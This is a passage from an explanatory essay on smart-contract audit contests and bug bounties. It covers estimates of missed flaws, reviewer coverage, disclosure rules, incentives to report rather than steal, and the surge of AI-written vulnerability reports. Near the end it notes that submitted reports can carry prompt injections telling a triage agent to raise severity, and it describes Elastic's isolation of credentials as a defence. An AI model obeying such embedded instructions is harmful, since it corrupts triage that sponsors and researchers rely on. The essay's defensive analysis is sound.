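With 8 flaws found once and 4 found twice, that is 64 / 8, so at least 8 flaws remain.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are N flaws, each found by an average of λ people. If people search independently and each has a small chance of finding any given flaw, a flaw has no finder with probability e^(−λ), one with probability λe^(−λ) and two with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Multiplying the last two probabilities by N gives the expected values of f1 and f2, and putting these into the formula gives Ne^(−λ), the expected number of flaws with no finder. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the number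 of unseen flaws, which is why it is a lower bound.

In the Numoen contest described earlier, three serious flaws had one finder each and two had two finders each, so the estimate is 9 / 4, or about two more serious flaws. This estimate is very unreliable because the counts are so small. If one more person had reported one of the three single-finder flaws, f1 would have been 2 and f2 would have been 3, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.7.

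The formula works better on many contests pooled together. In the contest data of Zhang and colleagues, about 54 percent of the exploitable flaws had one finder and about 22 percent had two. The formula then implies at least two thirds as many unseen flaws as seen ones. Contestants found 341 exploitable flaws, so at least about 230 more, or two per contest, would have gone unseen. Some such flaws did exist in live code generally. The same researchers searched deployed contracts and found 15 critical ones, which had put $22.5 million at risk and earned the researchers $102,660 in bounties.

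The estimate depends heavily on contestants searching independently. Suppose 100 contestants all run the same AI tool and do nothing else. Every flaw the tool can detect gets 100 reports, and every other flaw gets none. Both f1 and f2 are zero, so the formula can't be calculated, although the absence of rare finds would suggest that the search was complete. If one contestant also reads the code by hand and finds a single extra flaw, the sponsor has slightly more reason to worry but still can't tell how much the tool missed. Shared checklists, training courses and lists of past findings have a weaker form of the same effect, because they add finders only to familiar flaws.

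Friends who share findings, or one person with two accounts, also turn flaws with one finder into flaws with two, which lowers the estimate. Contestants can make the estimate too high by dividing up the code. If everyone examined a different file, each flaw would have one finder even if the crowd had found them all. The payout formulas encourage this division to some extent, because they reward people for looking where others don't. A judge who wrongly splits a pair of duplicates also raises the estimate, by adding two flaws to f1 and removing one from f2.

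A sponsor should therefore treat a high estimate of missed flaws as a reason to delay the launch and pay for another review, preferably by people who use different methods. A low estimate is weaker evidence, especially if most contestants used similar tools. Even this rough calculation is rarely possible for private audits, or for bounties that accept only the first report of each flaw, because they rarely produce the necessary data.

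### Whether reviewed projects lose less

Postmortems can't show whether review reduces theft, because they cover only the victims. Even if 80 percent of robbed projects had been reviewed, reviewed projects could still be robbed less often than others. For example, if 900 of 1,000 projects had been reviewed and thieves robbed 50, 40 of them reviewed, the theft rate would be 4.4 percent for reviewed projects and 10 percent for the others.

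Even this comparison could mislead, because projects that hold more money both buy more review and attract more thieves. For example, large projects might face a 20 percent chance of theft without review, and small ones a 4 percent chance. If review halves the chance and only the large projects buy it, thieves will rob 10 percent of the reviewed projects and 4 percent of the unreviewed ones, making review look harmful. There is also a bias in review's favor, because careful developers probably both write better code and pay for more review.

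No study seems to have solved this problem by comparing reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones. Researchers would at least have to match projects by type, age and the amount of money they held, and separate thefts that exploited contract code from thefts that used stolen keys. A platform could get much better evidence by using a lottery to decide which applicants receive free contests.

Comparing prize money with theft losses gives some indication of whether the contests are worthwhile. The 113 contests that Zhang and colleagues studied had prize pots totalling $6.7 million, or about $20,000 for each of the 341 exploitable flaws. The 28 thefts in their data from the first half of 2022 cost an average of $9.5 million. Attacks on stablecoins, which are currencies designed to hold a fixed value, account for most of that, and without them the average was about $2.3 million. Even at the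 lower figure, the contests would have paid for themselves if about one flaw in 120 would otherwise have led to a typical theft.

That seems likely but not certain. Developers or later auditors would have found some of the flaws anyway, and some of the projects may never have held much money. The calculation also leaves out platform fees and the developers' time. It supports paying for a first contest much more strongly than paying for a third or fourth.

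### Making reviewers pay for missed flaws

Contestants who miss a flaw lose only the reward for finding it, and private auditors who miss one still keep their fee. One remedy is coverage, in which the reviewer promises to pay part of the loss if thieves exploit a flaw in code it approved.

Sherlock offered Euler cover against losses from missed flaws. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock had already paid $3.3 million of the claim the day after the theft, and that it believed no auditor had previously repaid millions for a missed flaw. Sherlock had passed some of its risk to Nexus Mutual, whose members pool money against such losses. Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* reports that the mutual paid Sherlock $1 million and paid about $2.4 million to people who had bought cover on Euler directly.

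Sherlock paid only 2.3 percent of the loss, which may be too little to change how carefully a reviewer works. Spearbit, the audit business behind Cantina, quoted Venus a discounted $664,125 for ten and a half weeks of review, or about $63,000 a week. If a reviewer has promised $4.5 million and sees a 2 percent chance of having to pay, halving that chance would save $45,000 on average, which covers less than a week of extra work at Spearbit's price. At the same odds, a reviewer liable for the whole $197 million would save almost $2 million, enough for 31 extra weeks. But few audit firms could survive a bill that large, and any that accepted the risk would have to charge for it.

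Coverage also applies to only one of the four causes. At Euler, the reviewer had examined the function and missed the flaw, so the claim was clear. At Cork, the firms disagreed about who had been responsible for the hook. At Balancer, one firm had reported the flaw and others had reviewed code that did not contain it. At Venus, nobody had missed anything. Coverage for contract code also would not normally pay for losses from a stolen key.

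If reviewers had to pay for missed flaws, they would also have reason to define the scope narrowly and to report every conceivable problem, so they could later point to a warning. A long list of findings of undetermined severity would protect the reviewer but make it harder for developers to notice the important ones.

Coverage still provides information about how safe the code is. An auditor that offers $10 million of coverage at a low price shows more confidence in the code than one that only issues a clean report, and users should worry if an auditor refuses to offer coverage. These signals are reliable only if the auditor's own money is at risk and someone independent decides the claims. If outside investors supply the money, a careless auditor may lose little.

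In an open contest, it is hard to say who should pay for a missed flaw. A platform can't bill hundreds of contestants for a flaw that none of them reported, and few would enter if it tried. The platform could provide coverage itself, as Sherlock did, or hold back part of the lead researcher's fee for a year after launch. Holding back a quarter of a $20,000 fee would put only $5,000 at stake, so the researcher's reputation would probably remain the stronger incentive.

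## When findings are revealed to rivals, sponsors and the public

A report can reach rival researchers, the sponsor and the public at different times. The sooner the sponsor sees it, the longer developers have to repair the flaw. But rivals who see it during the search can copy it, and a thief who sees it before the repair can exploit the flaw. Contests therefore have separate rules for each audience. The table compares the usual rules at Code4rena, the stricter ones in Code4rena's *Live code rules*, and those in the *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* of the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development.

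| Contest | What rivals see | What the sponsor sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena, code not yet live | Usually all reports, once the deadline has passed | Reports as they arrive | The final report, usually with all submissions |
| Code4rena, live code | Nothing before the final report, unless the sponsor confirms that no submission affects live code | Reports as they arrive | The final report |
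| Fusaka | Each repair, as soon as developers publish it | Reports as they arrive | Each repair, then an official report |

### Keeping reports from rivals

If contestants could read each other's reports during the search, copying would be easier than searching. Under Code4rena's decay formula, the only finder of a high-severity flaw gets 10 points. If 20 rivals copied the report, each of the 21 contestants would get about 0.02 points. Researchers would soon learn to hold their reports until the last minute, so the sponsor would get them later.

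Sealing findings also wastes effort, because contestants keep working on flaws that someone has already reported. Code4rena tried to reduce this waste with weekly rounds. Researchers could submit from Tuesday to Friday, and the sponsor received the sorted findings on Monday. On Tuesday, anyone who had submitted in the first round could see what others had found, and new reports of those flaws earned nothing.

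Code4rena divided its prize money between rounds in a way that gave researchers a reason to delay their reports. In a four-week contest, 5 percent of the pool for serious flaws went to the first week, 10 percent to the second, 15 percent to the third and 70 percent to the last. Suppose the pool is $100,000 and a flaw found in the first week would earn a fifth of that week's money, or $1,000. A fifth of the last week's money would be $14,000, so the researcher should expect to earn more by waiting unless they think the chance of a rival reporting the flaw in the meantime is at least 93 percent. Competition is probably stiffer in the last week, but even if the researcher's share fell to a twentieth, that chance would have to be at least 71 percent. A sponsor who wants early reports should narrow the gap between early and late rewards.

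### What live judging gives away

In live judging, the judge starts grading reports while the contest is still open. Tong lists it among the features Code4rena added after Zellic bought the company. The sponsor learns sooner which reports deserve attention, and researchers learn whether their work meets the judge's standard. But if the judge's feedback also shows how many people have reported a flaw, it removes most of the risk from filing the same flaw twice.

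Drastic Watermelon works through an example at r = 0.9. A researcher reports a high-severity flaw once and learns from the judge's feedback that there are three reports of it, including their own. Each is worth 10 × 0.9^2 / 3 = 2.7 points. The researcher then files two more copies from other accounts. Each of the five reports is now worth 10 × 0.9^4 / 5 = 1.31 points, so the researcher's three total 3.94. The two honest finders drop from 2.7 points to 1.31 each.

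The feedback makes the gain nearly certain, because the researcher no longer has to guess whether anyone else has found the flaw. More rivals may still report it before the deadline, which would reduce everyone's points but not turn the gain into a loss. Code4rena's steeper decay makes the gain smaller, but the researcher's points still rise from 2.41 to 3.13.

According to Drastic Watermelon, some platforms have responded to this risk by delaying judging or disclosing only part of the results. Partial disclosure seems better, because prompt judging helps the sponsor regardless of what researchers learn. The judge can grade a report the day it arrives and tell the sponsor at once, while telling the researcher only whether it is valid. The judge can tell the researcher the number of duplicates at the deadline.

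### Repairing flaws during the contest

At Code4rena, sponsors could read reports during the contest but agreed not to fix the reported flaws or leak the findings until it ended. A fix in the public code would show rivals where the flaw was. It would also change the code while researchers were still studying it, and some could be partway through writing reports on a flaw that had already been removed.

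Withholding findings until a contest ends does little harm if the code has not launched. If someone reports a flaw on the second day of a three-week contest, the developers start the repair 19 days late, but no user has money in the code yet. In a live contract, the same delay would leave deposits exposed. Code4rena therefore let sponsors repair high-severity flaws in live contracts immediately if the report included a working proof of concept. To share the reward, people had to report the flaw before the repair or any other trace of it became public.

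The Fusaka contest applied a similar rule to every valid finding. Developers repaired each flaw in public as soon as someone reported it, and researchers then had to work on the newest version of the code. A duplicate counted only if it arrived before the repair or any public discussion of it appeared. The judges also ignored edits researchers made to their reports after that point, so no one could file a vague report early and fill in the details once the repair showed exactly what was wrong. Code4rena limits this tactic by locking each report two hours after submission.

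In Blockworks' *Ethereum puts Fusaka code under Sherlock’s magnifying glass*, Sherlock's chief executive, Jack Sanford, says that Sherlock's lead judge and the Ethereum Foundation assessed each report, then passed it to the team responsible for that part of the code. He says the teams prioritized the most severe flaws. Developers also repaired code in real time during an earlier contest on Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, according to Cantina's *Ethereum Foundation / Ethereum-Protocol*.

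Public repairs were acceptable because the Fusaka code was not yet running on the main network. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) describes the contest's aim as finding vulnerabilities before they could affect that network. The search ended on October 13, 2025, and the upgrade went live on December 3. Developers had 51 days to repair a flaw reported at the deadline and 79 days to repair one reported on the first day.

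The foundation also paid more for early reports. It doubled the points for valid findings reported in the first week and multiplied them by 1.5 in the second. A high-severity flaw normally carried 10 points and a medium-severity flaw 5, so a medium reported in the first week earned as many points as a high reported in the third. This bonus helps if researchers would otherwise have found the same flaws but delayed reporting them. It may hurt if researchers focus on flaws they can find quickly, since the most severe ones may take weeks of study.

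The results don't show which effect was larger. In its case study, Sherlock reports more than 510 participants and no critical findings, but four high-severity, two medium, eight low and 85 informational ones. *Beyond Code Reasoning* counts five highs. Sherlock says the multipliers were meant to speed up disclosure and repairs, but the case study doesn't include weekly counts of findings, so it can't show whether the multipliers worked.

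The size of the pot also makes it hard to isolate the effect of timing. The pot was to be $2 million if the worst flaw found was critical, $500,000 if it was high severity, $200,000 if medium and $50,000 if low. The worst was high severity, so the contest paid out of $500,000. The winner, Alexfilippov314, found several of the high-severity flaws and earned $151,669, according to Sherlock (2025). A foundation spokesperson told Blockworks that large pots attract top researchers, who often clear their schedules in advance. If so, researchers may have found some of the severe flaws more because of the prize than because of the early-report bonus.

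### Why contests usually come before launch

A contest invites everyone to read the code, including people who would rather exploit a flaw than report it for a prize. The contract holds no money before launch, but a dishonest contestant could find a flaw, keep it secret and steal users' deposits later. The main risk for that person is that someone else reports the flaw.

A researcher who withholds a flaw to exploit it later risks someone else reporting it, but that risk may be smaller than a sponsor would like. In the contest data of Zhang and colleagues, about 54 percent of exploitable flaws had only one finder, so nobody else in the contest would have reported them if that finder had kept quiet. Contests therefore rely heavily on individual researchers preferring a fairly certain prize to a larger but illegal gain later. Contest reports don't show withheld flaws, so there is no good way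 to count how often researchers choose the illegal gain.

Running the contest before launch also lets developers fix bugs without moving users' money or persuading users to switch to a new contract. The developers of a live contract may have to pause it before fixing it, and attackers can infer from the pause that something is wrong.

### When publication helps attackers

Publishing a contest's findings teaches other developers and lets users check what reviewers found, but it also gives attackers a list of mistakes to look for in other projects. Many blockchain projects copy each other's code, so a repair in one can reveal a flaw in dozens of others. In the Cork theft, the attacker exploited copied code 111 days after Uniswap's developers had published the caller check it lacked, though the attacker may have found the flaw independently.

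Warning the owners of copied code in private is difficult. In 2017, the developers of Monero, a currency designed for private payments, learned of a flaw that let attackers create coins. They disguised the purpose of the fix to protect users who had not yet installed it. Once Monero was safe, they privately warned the developers of other currencies with the same flaw. Someone, still unidentified, then used it to create 693 million units of one of those currencies, Bytecoin. In another case, researchers found flaws in a library that developers had copied into more than 1,600 public code repositories. The researchers couldn't warn that many people in confidence, so they narrowed the list to fewer than ten working currencies and decided which of those to trust.

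Code4rena has a procedure for researchers who find a flaw that the sponsor copied from another project. The researcher must first warn the original project, then file a placeholder in the contest that doesn't name that project. The placeholder includes a hash, a short string computed from the full report. Once it is safe to reveal the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the researcher filed the placeholder. This protects the researcher's claim to the reward without exposing the original project.

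Direct private reporting can also work quickly. On April 25, 2018, Cory Fields anonymously reported a critical flaw in the currency Bitcoin Cash. *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies*, by Fields, explains that an attacker could have made it unsafe to use the currency at all. The developers repaired the flaw without incident, and the public learned of it on May 7, 12 days after the report. Fields stayed anonymous at first because he was concerned for his safety, since a flaw of that kind could make strangers much richer or poorer.

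In a contest, nobody may discuss a finding until the final report appears. Code4rena publishes the report only after the judge settles the results, and a sponsor with stricter privacy needs can ask to keep the code or the findings private. But publication doesn't mean the sponsor has fixed everything. In 2023, Venus rejected the finding about donations, and the published report was available to anyone for more than two years before the attack on its Core Pool.

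Auditors have less to gain from reporting a flaw that the sponsor has published but not repaired. Code4rena generally treats findings in earlier audit reports as known issues, especially if the sponsor has acknowledged them and chosen not to act. A judge can still accept a report that shows a more serious attack, or one that shows a flaw is still there after the sponsor claimed to have repaired it. Otherwise, the report earns nothing, even though attackers can now read a description of the flaw. It would be safer to keep paying a small amount for evidence that an unrepaired flaw has become more dangerous, for example because more money is at risk.

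### Reporting, waiting or stealing

Someone who finds a flaw in a live contract can report it, steal the money, or wait. During the wait, users may deposit more money, and the finder may work out how to turn a minor flaw into a way to steal everything. But someone else may also report the flaw first.

Reporting is also risky, because the finder has to reveal the flaw before the project decides whether to pay. In Code4rena's bounties, for example, a report closed by default if the sponsor did not respond within 14 days. If a flaw already allows the theft of $10 million, a finder who cares only about money and expects to escape arrest will not report it for less than that.

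*Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to make a much smaller bounty sufficient. Developers independently write several versions of the same contract, preferably in different programming languages, and run them side by side. A transaction goes ahead only if all versions give the same result. Otherwise the contract stops, pays a bounty to the person who exposed the disagreement and returns the funds to their owners. An honest researcher can earn the bounty for a flaw in any one version, while a thief has to find an input that makes every version give the same wrong result.

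Let g be the number of times more likely it is for a flaw to affect at least one version than to affect all of them in the same way. Suppose honest researchers together find flaws at rate h, and the attacker, working alone, finds them at rate a. The attacker then finds a complete theft at the lower rate a/g. If the attacker already has a flaw in one version and keeps it secret, the chance of finding a complete theft before someone else claims the bounty is

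(a/g) / (h + a/g) = 1 / (αg + 1),

where α = h/a. Keeping quiet is therefore worth the contract's balance multiplied by that probability. Reporting pays better if

bounty > balance / (αg + 1).

Suppose a contract holds $10 million and the attacker is as productive as all the honest researchers combined, so α = 1. Breidenbach and colleagues estimate an average g of 4,400 for three versions, using data from an old NASA experiment in which teams independently wrote the same program. With that g, a bounty of about $2,300 would be enough. If the attacker were ten times as productive as the honest researchers combined, the bounty would have to be about $22,700. With α = 1 and a g of only 75, it would have to be about $132,000.

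The argument assumes that the attacker cares only about money, that honest researchers keep searching, and that the contract pays at once. It also assumes that finding a flaw in one version gives the attacker no head start on breaking the others. In practice such a flaw probably does help, which makes waiting more attractive than the formula implies.

A flaw that affects every version identically earns no bounty, so its finder must again choose between stealing and hoping the project will pay. That could easily happen with mistakes in a contract's design. Venus regarded donations as supported behaviour, so programmers writing separate versions from its design would probably all have let people use donations to get around the deposit limit. Separate versions are better at catching coding slips, such as a mistyped variable or a missing check that the design called for.

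Breidenbach and colleagues also found a way for an attacker to wait without risking the bounty. Transactions on Ethereum are visible before the network processes them. An attacker who has kept a flaw secret can watch for someone else's claim and pay a higher fee to have their own processed first. The attacker can therefore keep looking for a way to carry out a complete theft and still collect the bounty if an honest researcher finds the flaw.

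The paper's remedy is to disguise the claim. The researcher sends a deposit to a new address, so the transaction looks like an ordinary payment, and reveals its purpose later. An attacker can't tell when a rival has made a claim, so they would have to keep making deposits to be sure of having an earlier claim. In the paper's example of a $100,000 bounty over one week, a deposit of $278 is enough to make this strategy lose money on average.

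These results are proofs about a model and don't show that real finders respond as the model predicts. Breidenbach and colleagues built two working examples, a token and a simple game, and put the token on Ethereum with a $3,000 bounty. They argue that separate versions could have prevented most of nine well-known contract failures. But writing a contract three times costs more, and *SMACS* (2020) points out that running N versions on the blockchain costs about N times as much as running one. *SMACS* proposes running them on a separate test network instead and blocking any transaction on which they disagree.

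Projects can use part of the idea without writing extra versions by paying for flaws before anyone knows how to steal funds with them. A modest reward for a clear departure from the intended calculation, such as Balancer's rounding error, would give researchers a reason to report it early instead of keeping it until they found a way to exploit it.

### Paying thieves and protecting rescuers

Some projects negotiate with thieves after an attack. Euler offered to let its attacker keep 10 percent of the $197 million stolen, or nearly $20 million, in return for the rest. That was about 20 times the highest reward in its bounty programme. The attacker returned almost all of the money within about three weeks. Fear of arrest may have mattered more than the offer, because the attacker returned more than Euler had asked for and Roberts credits a team that put pressure on the attacker.

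Such offers make sense for a project that has just lost its users' savings, but they weaken the incentive to report flaws. If finders come to expect a 10 percent settlement, a bounty capped at $1 million can match it only when $10 million or less is at risk.

A settlement does not bind prosecutors, which reduces its appeal. In October 2022, a trader took about $110 million from the exchange Mango Markets and returned about $67 million under a deal that let him keep the rest. American prosecutors charged him with fraud that December. A jury convicted him in 2024, and a judge overturned the verdict in 2025.

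People who try to stop a theft in progress also face legal risk, because sometimes the only way to save the money is to take it before the thief does. After an attacker stole from several users of the Parity wallet in 2017, volunteers used the same flaw to move other users' funds to safety. Breidenbach and colleagues note that the community applauded, although the owners went without their money for weeks and had to trust the volunteers to return it. But in many countries only the authorities may seize property, so a rescuer could face the same charges as a thief.

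Safe-harbour agreements address part of this problem. In 2024, the Security Alliance, a non-profit group of blockchain security specialists, published a standard agreement that projects can adopt in advance. It applies once an attack is under way or about to begin. The rescuer must send the money to an address the project has chosen, normally within 72 hours, and receives a percentage of it, up to a cap. In return, the project promises not to sue, though prosecutors can still bring charges. Projects including Uniswap and Balancer have adopted the agreement, and rescuers recovered some of Balancer's money under its terms in November 2025.

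If a project pays more for rescuing money during an attack than for reporting the flaw beforehand, someone who has found a flaw may keep it secret until another person attacks. Projects can remove that reason to wait by paying no more for a rescue than for an early report.

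## What AI-written reports did to contests and bounties

Contest and bounty platforms wrote their rules for people who spent days finding a flaw and hours describing it. An AI agent can now do both in minutes for a few dollars. Some of the flaws it reports are not real, and the platform or sponsor has to work out which.

### What agents can find in contract code

A few years ago, software could detect only a small part of what contestants found. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 37 automated methods published between 2017 and 2022 and concluded that about four fifths of the exploitable flaws in their Code4rena data could not be detected by any of them. A tool needs a rule for recognising that something has gone wrong, and nearly all of the methods either used simple general rules, such as that a number must not outgrow the space set aside for it, or relied on programmers to write rules for each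 project.

The Redacted Cartel token had a flaw that such general rules miss. Owners of the token can give other people an allowance, which is a set amount they may spend on the owner's behalf. If Alice had given Bob an allowance of 10 tokens, a stranger called Eve could tell the contract to move zero tokens from Alice to Bob. The contract would then let Eve spend 10 of Alice's tokens, because it calculated Eve's new allowance from Bob's. Nothing crashed, so detecting the mistake required understanding what an allowance is for. Several rounds of auditing missed the flaw before an outsider reported it and earned $560,000.

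Language models can often work out what code is for. In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited since 2020. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them in simulation. Anthropic also tried two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total to a thief. The computing for one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. A thief would barely have broken even, but almost anyone could afford to check a contract at that price.

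In February 2026, OpenAI and Paradigm, an investment firm that had backed Code4rena, released a test called EVMbench. It draws about 120 severe flaws from 40 audits, most of them contests. Depending on the task, an agent has to find the flaws in the code, repair them without breaking anything else, or use them to steal funds on a private copy of a blockchain. The best model at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded at 72 percent of the thefts, compared with 32 percent for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Agents were less thorough at finding flaws, and sometimes stopped after the first. Contest reports are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

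Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes a more recent test in which the audit firm Dedaub gave a range of AI agents the code from eight of its past audits, without the original reports. Some agents were general models with a one-line request, and others were elaborate systems that mapped the code, searched it in parallel and tried to prove each flaw. Two to four human auditors had spent 4 to 30 working days on each audit.

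| Severity | Flaws the auditors reported | Of these, found by at least one agent | Flaws only agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 16 |

The agents improved quickly. In June 2026, the typical agent found 23 percent of the serious flaws that auditors had found in six audits of Solidity code. About four months later, it found 45 percent. By then, a plain model with a single short prompt beat the elaborate systems Dedaub had tested in June. The best purpose-built system still did better, finding 60 percent. Agents were weaker on code in Move, a less common language, where they found 9 of 28 serious flaws, up from 3.

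Dedaub's auditors found 61 of the 77 serious flaws in the table, or 79 percent, and the agents together found 48, or 62 percent. The agents caught 32 of the auditors' 61 flaws, just over half. If they caught the same share of all the serious flaws in the code, it contained about 92, including roughly 15 that neither group found. The true number of missed flaws is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for people to find tend to be hard for agents too.

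Mansouri concludes that agents cannot yet replace an audit, a conclusion that suits a firm that sells audits. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a stake in their results, because they sell the models they tested. Dedaub's results are fairly credible because they include 16 serious flaws its own auditors overlooked. But the firm ran each agent only once, and the audits were old enough that any published reports could have been in the models' training data. The auditors had also worked without AI, so the test can't show how well auditors perform with AI.

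Mansouri points out that a bounty hunter needs only one serious flaw in any project, whereas an auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in a particular project. Agents that find half the flaws are therefore already useful to bounty hunters. They are also cheap, with Dedaub's simplest agents costing $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code and its most expensive about $756.

### How many reports arrived, and how many were valid

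Bounty platforms received far more reports in 2026. HackenProof got about 6,100 a month in the third quarter, and submissions to Immunefi rose 136 percent in nine months. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that the third quarter was HackerOne's busiest on record. Volume was 22 percent higher than in the second quarter and 130 percent higher than a year earlier.

Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, describes January 2026 as part of a human-only era and says AI-driven volume began in February. But AI reports had arrived before then. A tool called XBOW topped HackerOne's American leaderboard in 2025, and HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents, according to SecurityBrief US. The number of AI reports probably became a problem in February. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, an essay from another audit firm, dates the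 change in the tools' abilities to the end of 2025.

The best evidence that AI caused the increase comes from Wordfence, a WordPress security company that asks researchers whether they used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 16 to about 66 percent. Submissions grew by 453 percent from October 2025. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have little reason to lie, although some may be embarrassed to admit using AI.

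Platforms say less about how many of these reports are valid. HackerOne says the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving but gives no figure. HackenProof says most submissions are noise, on a page that advertises its service for sorting them. *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) reports that when Google stopped accepting submissions about its open-source products around the start of October, it said the vast majority of automated ones were invalid. Fully autonomous agents did better in HackerOne's earlier count, with a success rate of 49 percent, but they probably included some of the most carefully built systems.

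The most useful figures come from a contest on Firedancer, the trading firm Jump Crypto's software for running the Solana blockchain. From April 9 to May 9, 2026, the contest offered up to $1 million for flaws in about 636,000 lines of code. The Taiwanese news report *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費* (吳, 2026) says 162 researchers submitted 809 reports, which described 127 distinct flaws. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, which implies that about 250 reports were valid and roughly 70 percent of the total were invalid.

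It is hard to tell how much of this is new. The Fusaka contest in 2025 also had far more submissions than valid issues, and bounty programmes reported duplicate rates of 30 to 40 percent years ago. But when many people run the same tools on the same code, duplicates should become more common. Lee says this is happening in bounties for open-source software, which anyone can scan. Audit contests have the same weakness, because every contestant gets the same files on the same day.

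### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Searching all of Firedancer's code with one of Dedaub's simplest agents would cost about $800 to $1,400, if the price per line were the same as for smart contracts. A contestant could submit the results without understanding them, but the sponsor's engineers have to work out what flaw each report describes and whether an attack could really happen. Jump's engineers had as many as 299 reports waiting at once and said that reviewing them delayed fixing important flaws.

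The search software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report, so checking them all would take between 695 and 1,390 hours. The smaller projects that many companies depend on have fewer people to do this. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an open-source maintainer describes getting 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. At 30 to 60 minutes each, checking them would take 10 to 40 hours a week.

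The time spent checking reports looks more reasonable per flaw found. At 30 to 60 minutes each, Jump would have spent 400 to 800 hours on the 809 contest reports, or three to six hours for each of the 127 distinct flaws. That is worthwhile for anything serious, even if Firedancer's reports took twice as long to check as Elastic's. Delay is the bigger problem, because if reports arrive faster than people can read them, a critical one may wait behind hundreds of worthless ones while the flaw stays open.

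### Having agents check the reports

Elastic built an AI system that checks reports for about $2 each. One agent assesses whether the flaw is real and who could exploit it, and a second challenges its conclusion. If a report seems plausible, the system tries to reproduce the attack on a temporary computer. It rejects about 70 percent of reports before that stage, even though they had already passed HackerOne's own AI filter.

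The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85 percent of 764 reports whose outcome was known. Agreement is a weak measure here because most reports are invalid. If engineers reject 70 percent of reports, a program that rejected everything would agree with them 70 percent of the time and miss every real flaw. A more useful measure for sponsors is the share of valid reports the system rejects, especially severe ones. Elastic has a person make the final decision on every report, which limits the damage, but someone who sees dozens of correct rejections in a row may stop checking them carefully.

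HackerOne goes further and lets agents close clear duplicates, spam and other simple cases. Lee says agents process close to half of all reports and, on these, are at least as accurate as human analysts. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. This protects experienced researchers better than new ones, who may assume the rejection was correct.

Reports can also contain prompt injections, such as an instruction to raise the severity. Elastic therefore keeps its HackerOne credentials away from the agent and has separate software post the agent's conclusions.

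Requiring proof makes checking easier, because a computer can run a test that shows whether the attack works. XBOW, which reported 285 vulnerabilities on its way to the top of the HackerOne leaderboard, uses ordinary programs to confirm what its models find. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's development, warns against trusting a language model's vulnerability reports. Mozilla now requires a reproducible test case for Firefox, a change that its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) links to a growing number of duplicates.

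However, a proof of concept can succeed in a test that doesn't resemble real use. For example, the test might give the attacker powers that only the project's owner has, and a person still has to notice this. AI also writes these proofs now, so they are no longer evidence that someone worked to understand the flaw. Immunefi, which hosted the Firedancer contest, already required a runnable proof and an identity check, but most of the reports were still invalid.

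### Checking identities, limiting volume and warning about duplicates

HackerOne began requiring identity verification for bounty reports between July and September 2026. Verification makes it harder for a banned person to return under another name, but it doesn't stop a verified person from sending 50 bad reports. In the Firedancer contest, the average was five per researcher.

One response is to cap the number of reports. Code4rena did this for people with no track record, and HackerOne now gives companies more control over how many reports they accept and from whom. Jump instead limited each Firedancer report to 3,000 characters, about 500 words. That reduces the reading time per report, though a complicated flaw may not fit. GitHub has split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

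A cap on reports per researcher may keep out serious flaws if researchers are bad at picking their best findings. Someone allowed three reports may leave out an odd-looking critical flaw in favour of three familiar ones. A cap that rises with each valid report and falls with each invalid one would be better than a fixed number.

Another way to save work is to warn researchers that a report looks like a duplicate before they file it. In a bounty that pays only the first finder, most people would then give up, and nobody would have to read the report. But a thief could submit guesses about a live system and learn from the warnings which flaws are real and still unrepaired. In a contest that splits rewards, the warnings would help cheaters in the same way as live judging.

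Sponsors are safer running the common AI tools first, sharing the findings with contestants and paying nothing for repeats, as Code4rena did with V12. For code that is not yet live, this seems the best response to duplicates, since it removes the flaws that many contestants would otherwise report. At Dedaub's prices, running several simple agents on 10,000 lines of code would cost under $100. A sponsor with live code would have to fix what the tools found before publishing the list.

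### What a filing fee deters

In October 2026, Jump began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they submitted to Firedancer's bounty programme. One SOL was worth about $100, and Jump doesn't refund it even if the report is valid.

Suppose a report has a chance p of earning a reward R, the fee is f, and finding and writing up the flaw costs the researcher e. Filing makes financial sense if

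p × R > f + e, or p > (f + e) / R.

The table shows the lowest chance of success at which filing a report is worth the cost. It assumes that a report once took a person ten hours at $50 an hour and that an agent now produces one for $2.

| | $1,000 reward | $10,000 reward | $100,000 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no fee | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI agent, no fee | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| AI agent, $100 fee | 10.2% | 1.02% | 0.102% |

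Without a fee, an AI report with one chance in 50,000 of winning $100,000 is worth filing. The fee raises the minimum chance that makes filing worthwhile about fiftyfold, but that is only a fifth of the minimum when a report took ten hours of work. The fee's dollar value also changes with the price of SOL. At $73 per SOL, and ignoring effort, the fee deters reports with less than a 7.3 percent chance of winning $1,000 or less than a 0.073 percent chance of winning $100,000.

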